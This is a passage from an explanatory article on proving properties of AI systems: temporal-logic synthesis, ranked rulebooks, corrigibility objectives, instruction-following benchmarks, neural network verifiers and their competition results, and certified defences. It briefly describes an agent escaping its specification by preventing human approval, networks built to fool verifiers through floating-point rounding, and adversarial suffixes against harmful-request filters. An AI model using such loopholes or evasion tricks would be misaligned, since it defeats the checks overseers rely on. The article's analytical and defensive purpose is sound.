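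An agent can meet the first requirement by sending constantly, or the second by never sending. A run can satisfy both if the person approves every report, but no agent can guarantee both, because the person may never approve anything. Reactive synthesis searches for a program that meets a temporal specification whatever its environment does, and it would show that none exists for these two requirements.

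Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that the worst-case computation required for synthesis from full linear temporal logic grows doubly exponentially with the length n of the specification, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 6, that is already about 18 quintillion.

A restricted form of specification called GR(1) takes much less time to solve. Apart from rules about which steps are allowed, a GR(1) specification has the form "if these conditions hold again and again, then those conditions hold again and again". The reporting agent's specification fits this form. If the person gives approval again and again, the agent must again and again reach a point where no request is outstanding, which it can do by waiting for the next approval. The solving time is polynomial in the number of states, although the number of states still doubles with every yes-or-no variable.

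The added assumption also creates a loophole. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so an agent that could stop the person from ever approving anything would satisfy the specification without sending any reports.

### Ranking requirements instead of combining them

Designers who expect requirements to conflict can specify which should give way. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the rulebooks, or ranked sets of rules, that they used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule scores every possible course of events by how badly it violates the rule. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a more important rule. So if avoiding collisions ranks above staying in lane, a car should cross a solid line to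 avoid a cyclist, however far it has to cross.

Two rules may also have equal rank or no ranking between them. This makes rulebooks more general than either weighted sums or strict rankings (*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, 2026). The order can depend on the situation. In *ScenicRules* (2026), progress may rank above some traffic rules for an ambulance on duty, so it may drive against traffic.

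The number of rules in such a system is a poor measure of how much the system requires. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules, including obeying traffic lights and limiting sudden changes in acceleration. But the rules on turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that the software never counts as violated, and two others measure only how closely the car follows a recorded drive.

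With a finite set of options, a rulebook always leaves at least one option that no other beats, even if every option breaks some rule. A proof can therefore show that the car chose an option that no available alternative beats, but not that the car never crosses a solid line. Strict priority is also awkward when outcomes are uncertain. If any reduction in the chance of a collision outranks everything else, the best choice is never to drive, because driving always carries some risk.

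Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies ranking to AI assistants. An assistant is corrigible if it lets people correct it and shut it down. Nayebi's design has four safety objectives, followed by usefulness:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Be useful.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights α₁ to α₅. Nayebi caps the usefulness score between −B and B, so with suitable weights it cannot outweigh a loss of safety. Acting without approval lowers the top score from +1 to −1, which costs the assistant 2α₁. In return, it can gain at most 2α₃ on truthfulness, α₄ on irreversible effects and 2Bα₅ on usefulness. It gains nothing on the off switch, which waiting already preserves. The assistant therefore always waits if

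α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅.

Nayebi proves that, with similar conditions on the other weights, an assistant making a single decision meets the safety objectives exactly and is then as useful as those objectives allow. The proof assumes that truth and irreversible effects are defined exactly and that the assistant finds the best policy. It does not rule out a corrigible assistant that is harmful on average. To rule that out, Nayebi also assumes that the overseer reliably shuts the assistant down when its action looks worse than stopping, and that shutting down is not itself harmful on average.

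In practice, an assistant would learn these scores from data. Nayebi's abstract describes the permitted learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorems require a limit on the error for every possible history. Somebody would have to prove that this worst-case limit holds for the trained network before the guarantee applied.

The conditions become severe when the assistant makes a series of decisions. Let γ be the weight the assistant gives to the next step relative to the present one, and let S be the sum of the weights with usefulness counted at its cap. A safety margin is the amount by which safe behaviour outscores unsafe behaviour, and the theorem requires every margin to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ). The margins depend on the same weights, and the smallest is always less than a fifth of S, so γ must be below 1/11. Reinforcement learning commonly uses values above 0.9.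 Widening the gaps between weights as γ approaches 1, as Nayebi suggests, cannot satisfy the condition, because S grows as well.

The theorem's bound on the probability of failure also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each step. At γ = 1/12, ten steps multiply the error by more than five billion. Unless the learned scores are almost perfect, the bound is vacuous, meaning true but too weak to be useful. The one-step theorem proves that ranked objectives can work together, but the multi-step theorem does not yet cover assistants that plan ahead.

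*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) argues that, in the worst case, a group of N people and AI systems must exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits before their estimates agree to within ε on M objectives. In the example behind this bound, each participant privately holds one number per objective, and everyone must estimate the scaled sum.

The dependence on N, the number of participants, looks too strong. The proof counts communication separately for each pair of participants, but one participant could collect everyone's rounded numbers and send back the total, which takes about 2N short messages instead of N². The growth with M, the number of objectives, is better supported because each objective in the example involves new numbers. Twice as many objectives need about twice as much communication, but this growth doesn't set a maximum number of objectives.

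### Adding up the chances of failure

Once each requirement has its own proof, proving them all together is easy. If one proof shows that a program never leaks a password and another shows that it never writes outside its folder, together they prove both requirements, provided the proofs describe the same program and their assumptions are compatible.

A probabilistic guarantee that a system meets all its requirements weakens as requirements are added. By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual chances. If a system has 100 requirements and a 1 in 10,000 chance of violating each during a task, the chance that it violates any of them is at most 1%, however the failures are related. The chance is about 0.995% if the failures are independent and 0.01% if they always occur together.

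A designer who relies on the same union bound to keep the total chance of failure below one in a million across 1,000 requirements needs a one-in-a-billion guarantee for each. Testing could support that figure at 95% confidence only after about three billion trials without a failure.

### How many instructions language models follow

Language models are far less reliable than this, though they are improving quickly. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report that must contain up to 500 given words. When given all 500, the best of 20 models included 68% of them.

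Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools, reran that test in May 2026. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* found that newer models could include all 500 words. With a larger vocabulary, GPT-5.5 stayed at about 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes failed mainly because it used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report, rather than because it lost track of the words.

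A text that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still omits about 50, so it would fail a requirement to include every word. Required words are also unusually easy to combine, because adding one rarely makes another harder to include.

Mixed instructions are much harder. Vasileva tested 15 models on up to twelve constraints at once, excluding sets of constraints that conflicted, and used programs to check every answer. GPT-5.5 again did best, but with seven or more constraints it satisfied them all less than half the time. Twelve of the models fell below half with three constraints or fewer. With eight constraints, the models satisfied each one 41% of the time on average, but all eight only 5.7% of the time. Planning the answer first did not help, and a second pass or five attempts let a model handle only one or two more constraints.

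In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules on things such as length, wording and paragraph count. With 80 rules, no model produced an answer that followed all of them.

The results of these experiments depend heavily on how compliance is checked. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, cites a test with ten instructions in which 66% of answers counted as fully compliant when an AI judge checked them, but only 21% when a program did.

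Researchers disagree about why compliance falls. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) attributes this to interference between instructions. In its main example, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions and, by obeying the one to output JSON, a rigid data format, broke four of the others. Vasileva finds that failures are nearly independent, and that instructions that fail together mostly concern the same feature of the answer, such as its format or number of sentences. The two accounts may be compatible, since using JSON as the format affects many other constraints. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* combines instructions at random, so some failures may come from instructions that no answer could satisfy together.

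Vasileva also gave the models 444 tasks that were impossible by design, such as avoiding the letter "e" while including the word "telephone". In conflicts of this type, the models included the required word 73% of the time and never avoided the banned letter. All 15 models showed the same preference, so they were in effect following an unwritten ranking of the requirements.

Each of Vasileva's constraints comes with a program that checks it, so even with an unreliable model, a developer could withhold every answer that fails a check. If the programs are correct, every answer that reaches the user will satisfy all the constraints, and the model's reliability will affect only how often the user gets an answer. A developer cannot do this for most of the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, because nobody has a program that decides whether an answer follows them.

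## How is a property of a trained network proved, and why is it hard?

For some properties, a verifier can guarantee what a trained network will do with its next input, which a program that checks answers one at a time cannot. This is possible because the trained network is a fixed function, N. The user supplies an input condition P and an unsafe output condition Q, and the verifier tries to show that no input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)).

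If an image classifier must give the same label to every slightly altered copy of a photograph, P(x) means that no pixel of x differs from the photograph by more than a set amount, and Q means that some other label scores at least as high as the original. Other properties compare two inputs or two networks. Bollig's examples are a lender's network that must treat two applicants alike if they differ only in gender, and a small network that must give the same labels as the large one it replaces. A verifier can check these properties by treating the two computations as one bigger network.

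The methods are easiest to follow on a network small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

The claim is that y never exceeds 2.5, so Q is "y > 2.5". We call h₁ and h₂ units. A unit is active when its input is positive and ReLU passes it on unchanged, and inactive when ReLU outputs zero.

### Bounding the output

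Interval arithmetic tracks the range of each quantity separately. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The bound on y is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because tracking the ranges separately ignores that both units depend on x₂.

Linear bound propagation does better because it keeps each bound as a formula in the inputs. When z lies between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Applying this to both units gives

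y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which cannot happen with separate ranges. But 3 is still too high, because the line fits ReLU poorly in the middle. At z = 0 the line is at 1, while ReLU(0) is 0.

For a lower bound, any line αz with slope α from 0 to 1 works, because ReLU(z) is at least αz. In the example, slope 0 for both units gives y ≥ 0, which is exact, and slope 1 gives only y ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a method called α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes by gradient descent, as in network training. Every slope in the range gives a true bound, so a poor choice makes the result looser but never false. The two best tools in the last two annual competitions for neural network verifiers both use α-CROWN.

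Interval and linear bounds are both sound, at least in exact arithmetic. Neither method is complete, because both can be inexact for unstable units, whose input can change sign within the allowed range. They are exact for the other units, which are called stable.

### Splitting into cases

If we fix which units are active, the network becomes an ordinary linear formula. The example has four cases:

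| h₁ | h₂ | Formula for y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2x₁ | 2 |
| active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| inactive | active | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

So y never exceeds 2, which proves the claim. But n units can give 2ⁿ cases, and for 300 units that is about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

Branch and bound tries to settle many cases together. It computes a cheap bound, and if the bound fails, it splits one unit into its active and inactive cases and computes a bound for each. In the example, the first bound is 3, so the verifier splits h₁:

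1. If h₁ is inactive, y equals h₂, which is at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 and therefore at most 2. This proves the claim for that half without a split on h₂.
2. If h₁ is active, y is at most x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which can still reach 3. The verifier splits h₂ and gets 2x₁ or x₁ + x₂, both at most 2.

The proof ends with three cases instead of four. This saving is trivial, since the verifier computed five bounds to get it, but it grows quickly with the size of the network. If a network has 300 unstable units and a bound succeeds after 20 of them are split, that single bound covers all 2²⁸⁰ combinations of the other 280.

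In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems for five image classifiers. They noticed that bounds nearly always improve as a verifier splits further along a branch, so the verifier can split several units at once and skip the intermediate steps. This cut average running time by 17–30%.

A verifier can also split the input range instead of splitting units. In the example, one cut at x₁ = 1/2 is enough. Below the cut, the earlier bound shows that y is at most x₁ + 2, and so at most 2.5. Above it, the input to each unit lies between −0.5 and 2, which allows the tighter linear bound ReLU(z) ≤ 0.8(z + 0.5). This shows that y is at most 1.6x₁ + 0.8, and so at most 2.4.

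But this approach can never prove the stronger claim that y is at most 2, which is also true. However finely we cut the square of inputs, the piece with its corner at x₁ = x₂ = 1 always gets a bound slightly above 2, because h₂ is unstable there. Splitting on units does prove the stronger claim. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if it splits on units and solves exactly any case with no units left to split.

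### Handing the problem to an exact solver

Mixed-integer programming finds the largest value of a linear formula when some of the variables must be whole numbers. To encode a unit h = ReLU(z) with z between −2 and 2, we add a variable b that must be 0 or 1 and require

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2b, h ≤ z + 2(1 − b).

If b = 1, the second and fourth conditions force h = z. If b = 0, the first and third force h = 0. A solver maximizing y in the example would return 2. The encoding is closely related to linear bound propagation. If b can take any value between 0 and 1, adding the last two conditions gives h ≤ z/2 + 1, the same line as before.

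An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") combines logical search with arithmetic. Here each unit becomes the statement "either z ≤ 0 and h = 0, or z > 0 and h = z". Bollig shows that a short translation of this kind turns any ReLU network into linear real arithmetic, a logic for which an algorithm can decide every statement. Given enough time, a computer can therefore answer any question about a ReLU network that this logic can express. Both kinds of solver are sound and complete if they calculate exactly, but they still have to search through cases.

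### Why some networks must be hard

No clever encoding can avoid the search for every network. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle. A puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, show how to turn any such puzzle into a network with a single hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and the network contains two kinds of part:

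- For each variable, ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) measures how far x is from ½. It reaches ½ only if x is exactly 0 or 1.
- For each clause, one unit measures whether the inputs violate it. For "A or B or not C" the unit is ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 when A and B are false and C is true, and 0 for every other choice of true and false.

The output y is the sum of the first parts minus the sum of the second parts. With n variables, y can reach n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and no clause is violated. The claim "y always stays below n/2" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs a network of only 600 units, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also be fast on all 3-SAT puzzles.

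3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check and that a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Finding an unsafe input is also NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange show that it is enough to guess which units are active, because a linear program can quickly check the rest. So unless P = NP, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on all ReLU networks.

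The problem remains hard even if the weights can take only three values: one negative, one positive and zero. It becomes easy if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit.

Proofs of safety may also have to be long, even though counterexamples are short. Unless NP = coNP, which is widely doubted, some true claims about networks have no proof of polynomial length in any system where proofs are quick to check. Better proof search cannot find short proofs of those claims.

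The original proof, in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), contained a mistake. It used a different formula to force each input close to 0 or 1, but that formula also accepts ½. Sälzer and Lange fixed this and a gap in the other half of the proof, so the theorem still holds.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. A network trained to steer a drone is unlikely to encode a hard logic puzzle. A network may also have far fewer than 2ⁿ cases. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a straight line, so 300 units divide a square of inputs into at most 45,151 pieces. But the theorem doesn't show that trained networks are easy to verify either, so the only way to find out is to try verifying them.

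### ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tried it on ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the "intruder". Its designers first stored the right advice for every situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for the onboard hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft would be at similar heights.

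Each network had 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. Its five inputs were the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Its outputs were scores for five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the lowest score marked the best advice. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a fault between the tested points. Previous specialised verifiers had handled only networks with about 10 to 20 hidden units.

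Reluplex is an SMT solver built on the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs. The simplex method starts with values that violate some of the conditions and adjusts them step by step until the conditions hold. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU unit as separate variables, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, and repairs these violations in the same way. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after repairing that unit five times.

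Katz and colleagues first compared it with general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours for each. Two of the solvers answered none, and the best answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds for any of them. They then tested ten properties, including these seven:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
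| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
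| If the aircraft are at very different heights, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
| If they are at very different heights and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

Of the two false properties, the last exposed a real discrepancy between the network and the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. The other failed in 35 networks because of a fault in the specification, and the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away.

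The running times also show how far practice can be from the worst case. After Reluplex had split about 10% of the units, the bounds often settled all the others. The cost depended heavily on how large a set of inputs the property covered, though. For one test point, proving that the advice stayed the same took 6 seconds when each input could vary by 0.01, and four hours when each could vary by 0.1. (*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.)

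These proofs concern the advice that the networks give in each situation. They don't show that an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision, and Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work on that question. Their tool, Reluplex, used ordinary rounded computer arithmetic because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. It regularly measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they warned that this "does not guarantee soundness".

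### The network that actually runs

Rounding causes a second problem, even if the verifier is exact. The proof concerns a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, the function always increases with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, it returns 0.9375 for 15 and about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger input. A proof that relied on the function never decreasing would not be valid for the running code.

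If a claim has some margin, errors this small usually don't matter. The example network never exceeds 2, so rounding could not push it past 2.5. But Szász and colleagues show that someone who builds a network in bad faith can make the deployed version behave completely differently from the one the verifier examined. We can add a simplified version of their attack to the example:

s = 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, y′ = y + 2 ReLU(1 − s).

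In exact arithmetic s is 1, so the extra term is zero and a verifier can correctly prove that y′ never exceeds 2. A 32-bit computer that works from left to right gets s = 0, and y′ can then reach 4. If the computer does the subtraction before adding 1, it gets s = 1 and the proved bound holds.

Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations in this way and change their behaviour accordingly. None of the verifiers they tested correctly bounded the outputs of the deployed networks. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because the proof would still not have applied to the network as deployed.

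Interval arithmetic can give bounds that contain the deployed network's output if it uses the same number format and an order of operations that produces the extreme values. That order is hard to know because parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order on each run. *TAO* (2025) notes that developers can make the order reproducible, but that doing so takes considerable engineering and slows the computation.

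A more direct approach is to verify the code that runs. Software-level verifiers take a network written as a C program and follow the rounding rules for every operation. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 problems, ranging from single functions to whole networks, with a limit of 15 minutes of processor time for each. They knew the right answers in advance. For some functions of one variable, they had tried all of the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit inputs.

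On average, the tools gave the right answer to 11% of the problems and the wrong one to 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. CBMC solved the most, 371, but also raised 121 false alarms about correct code. More seriously, another tool, PeSCo, issued ten false certificates, all for networks that Manino and colleagues had built from logic puzzles using a corrected form of the 3-SAT construction.

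ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, solved 162 problems and made no mistakes. The whole networks on which it succeeded were mostly tiny. Among the networks built from logic puzzles, it solved all those with five variables, four with eight, and none with more. The tools have not improved steadily since. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 problems but got ten wrong, and its 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

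Verifiers that work with real numbers can handle far larger networks than this. For now, a developer usually has to choose between a proof about an idealised version of a useful network and a proof about the exact code of a very small one. Szász and colleagues suggest that running the network in fixed-point arithmetic might avoid this choice. Fixed-point numbers have a set number of digits after the point, so each rounding error has a known limit, and sums come out the same in any order unless one overflows.

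## How large a network can be verified today, and for what?

The largest network in VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, has 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion, some 7,000 times as many. The companies behind the strongest closed models do not publish their models' sizes. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In 2025 the best tool solved every problem about the 138-million-parameter network but only 62.5% of the problems about networks nearly 2,000 times smaller.

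### What the competition shows

Each VNN-COMP problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool scores by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of similar cost, with at most one graphics card. They normally allow about six hours for a whole set of problems, so most problems get seconds or minutes.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a main track of 3,373 problems in 24 sets. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 with no recorded errors. Its two developers created it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

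The 94% figure depends on the mix of problems, nearly a third of which concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 problems about image classifiers, a set chosen to include some that it had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

Progress on older problems has been fast. Reluplex took 110 hours to prove one ACAS Xu property for 41 of the 45 networks. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including that property for every network, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

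Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give results for each set of problems. These are α,β-CROWN's results on five of them:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
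| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 20 minutes on average | 17 | 1 | 0 |

VGG-16 is easier than its size suggests because in some of its problems only one pixel can change. Such a small change leaves most units stable, so the linear bounds stay tight. The transformer and CIFAR-100 sets are harder partly because their proposers removed problems that a simple bound could solve.

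### Wrong answers

The organisers recorded 1,135 wrong answers in the main track in 2026. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 of them, and its developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that processed its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. These totals include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. False proofs are more dangerous because a user would rely on them.

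False proofs are also harder to detect. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they find a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. One set in 2025 avoided this problem by using 50 properties that were all false by design, with well-hidden counterexamples. CORA wrongly certified 18 of them and NeuralSAT wrongly certified 12.

Rounding makes wrong answers harder to count, because the same input can violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues counted 62 wrong answers when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly, and 495 when they accepted near misses of up to a millionth. Most of the 495 came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and has no sound method of proof. The organisers want every tool to eventually output proofs, which a separate checker could use to catch a verifier's mistakes.

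### What the proofs are about

Most of the properties concern stability, meaning that the label must stay the same when the input changes slightly. Some go further and require, for example, that a network predicting the remaining life of an aircraft part respond in the right direction when a measurement changes. A network that plans the flow of electricity must keep it roughly within the power lines' limits, and a controller for a simulated drone must return the drone to a steady state.

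None of these properties resembles "does not deceive" or "does not help with weapons". Nobody can yet state deception as a condition on a network's inputs and outputs. Proving stability would not rule out harmful behavior, since a network that gives the same harmful answer to every version of a question is stable.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works on much larger networks because it treats the network as a black box. To classify an image, a program makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every colour value. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the winning label stays the same after any change to the image smaller than

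radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

A normally distributed quantity has probability p of falling below its mean plus Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.16 when p = 0.99.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the original label's region from the region where the network gives a different label, and an attacker shifts the image straight towards that boundary. Only 1% of the noisy copies cross the boundary, so it must lie 2.33 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 1.16. A shift of 1.16 puts the image on the boundary, with half of the noisy copies on each side. After any smaller shift, the original label still has a majority.

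The radius is a distance, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. If an attacker changes them all equally, a radius of 1.16 allows a change of 0.003 in each, which is less than one of the 255 steps in which computers usually store brightness. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a distance of √3, or about 1.73, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. It usually doesn't cover moving the whole photograph sideways by one pixel either, because that changes so many values.

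The guarantee is probabilistic because the program estimates p from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.23. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is 1.90, so a hundred times as much computation extends the radius by only about 55%. More noise also extends it, but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed the correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the test images.

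### Transformers and text

Language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than simple ReLU networks, partly because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x × x lies between 0 and 1, but a verifier that tracks the two factors separately must allow values down to −1. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The networks classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. In 2025, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their verification problems unsolved, even though each colour value could change by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

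Text also has no obvious equivalent of a small change. There is nothing halfway between two words, so normally distributed noise cannot turn one sentence into a slightly different one. A program could add noise to a sentence's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside a model, but "take the tablets" and "do not take the tablets" may have similar embeddings, while two sentences with the same meaning may have very different ones.

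The sentence classifiers in the competition show how this limits a proof. A language model turns each sentence into an embedding, which the benchmark reduces to 30 numbers. A small network with 128 hidden units then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the embeddings. The property to be proved is that the network labels every point in the box correctly. It was false for 647 of the 1,080 boxes, though the point that violates it may not match any real sentence. For the other 433 boxes, the proof covers only rewordings whose embeddings fall inside the box, and only the small network, not the language model that produces the embeddings.

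Other methods give guarantees about edits to the text itself. Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed one called erase-and-check in 2023. Suppose a filter recognises a request as harmful, and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end to get it past the filter. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to 20. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of these versions is the original request, which the filter recognises as harmful, so the attack always fails.

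This guarantee holds for a language model of any size, because the proof uses only the filter's output on the original request. It does not cover a request that the attacker rewords or one that the filter failed to classify as harmful in the first place. The filter also needs a lot of computation if the extra tokens can be anywhere. To cover up to five of them in a prompt of 100 tokens, it would have to check about 79 million versions of the prompt.

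### Networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. In the simplest method, the training program computes interval bounds for each example and penalises the network when the bounds are too loose to guarantee the right label. Training then favours weights for which bounds that take little compute are tight enough.

Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained with a variant of this method. These are the four that classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. An image is "certified" if α,β-CROWN proved within 1,000 seconds that the label was correct for every allowed change.

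| Largest change to each colour value | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Training for the larger change lowers ordinary accuracy by about 27 percentage points. For the smaller change, it is unclear which network is more robust, because the true share of robust images is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. A faster verifier could show which is more robust, but it could not make either network more accurate.

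A more radical approach is to put a small network between a large model and the actions it controls. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) do this in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* with a design called FEARL. A large model, the controller, processes camera images and instructions in ordinary language, then outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1, called the context. A small safety module uses the context and readings from safety sensors to choose the action.

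The safety module has two layers of 32 units. In one indoor navigation task, it receives 12 context numbers and 11 distances from a laser scanner, so it has only about 2,000 parameters. A typical property is that the module never chooses to move forward when an obstacle is close ahead. The property must hold for every possible context, so it does not depend on what the controller perceives or whether the controller hallucinates.

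Training does not make the module safe everywhere, so a verifier maps the regions of its input space where it appears safe. Inside these certified regions, the robot carries out the module's action directly. Elsewhere, a separate program called a shield checks each action and replaces any unsafe one. Corsi and colleagues report that the shield rarely intervened and that no safety violations occurred in any of their three simulated settings. They also transferred the indoor navigation policy to a physical robot without retraining.

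The certificate is probabilistic. At a chosen confidence level, unsafe inputs make up at most a fraction ρ of the certified regions' volume. But the violation rate can exceed ρ because robots encounter some situations more often than others. If ρ is 0.1% and some situations occur 50 times as often as they would if all were equally likely, the violation rate could be as high as 5% under the theorem. The design also covers only rules about what the safety sensors measure, so it can keep a robot from driving into a patient but not from bringing the patient the wrong medicine.

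### Steady progress or a lasting gap?

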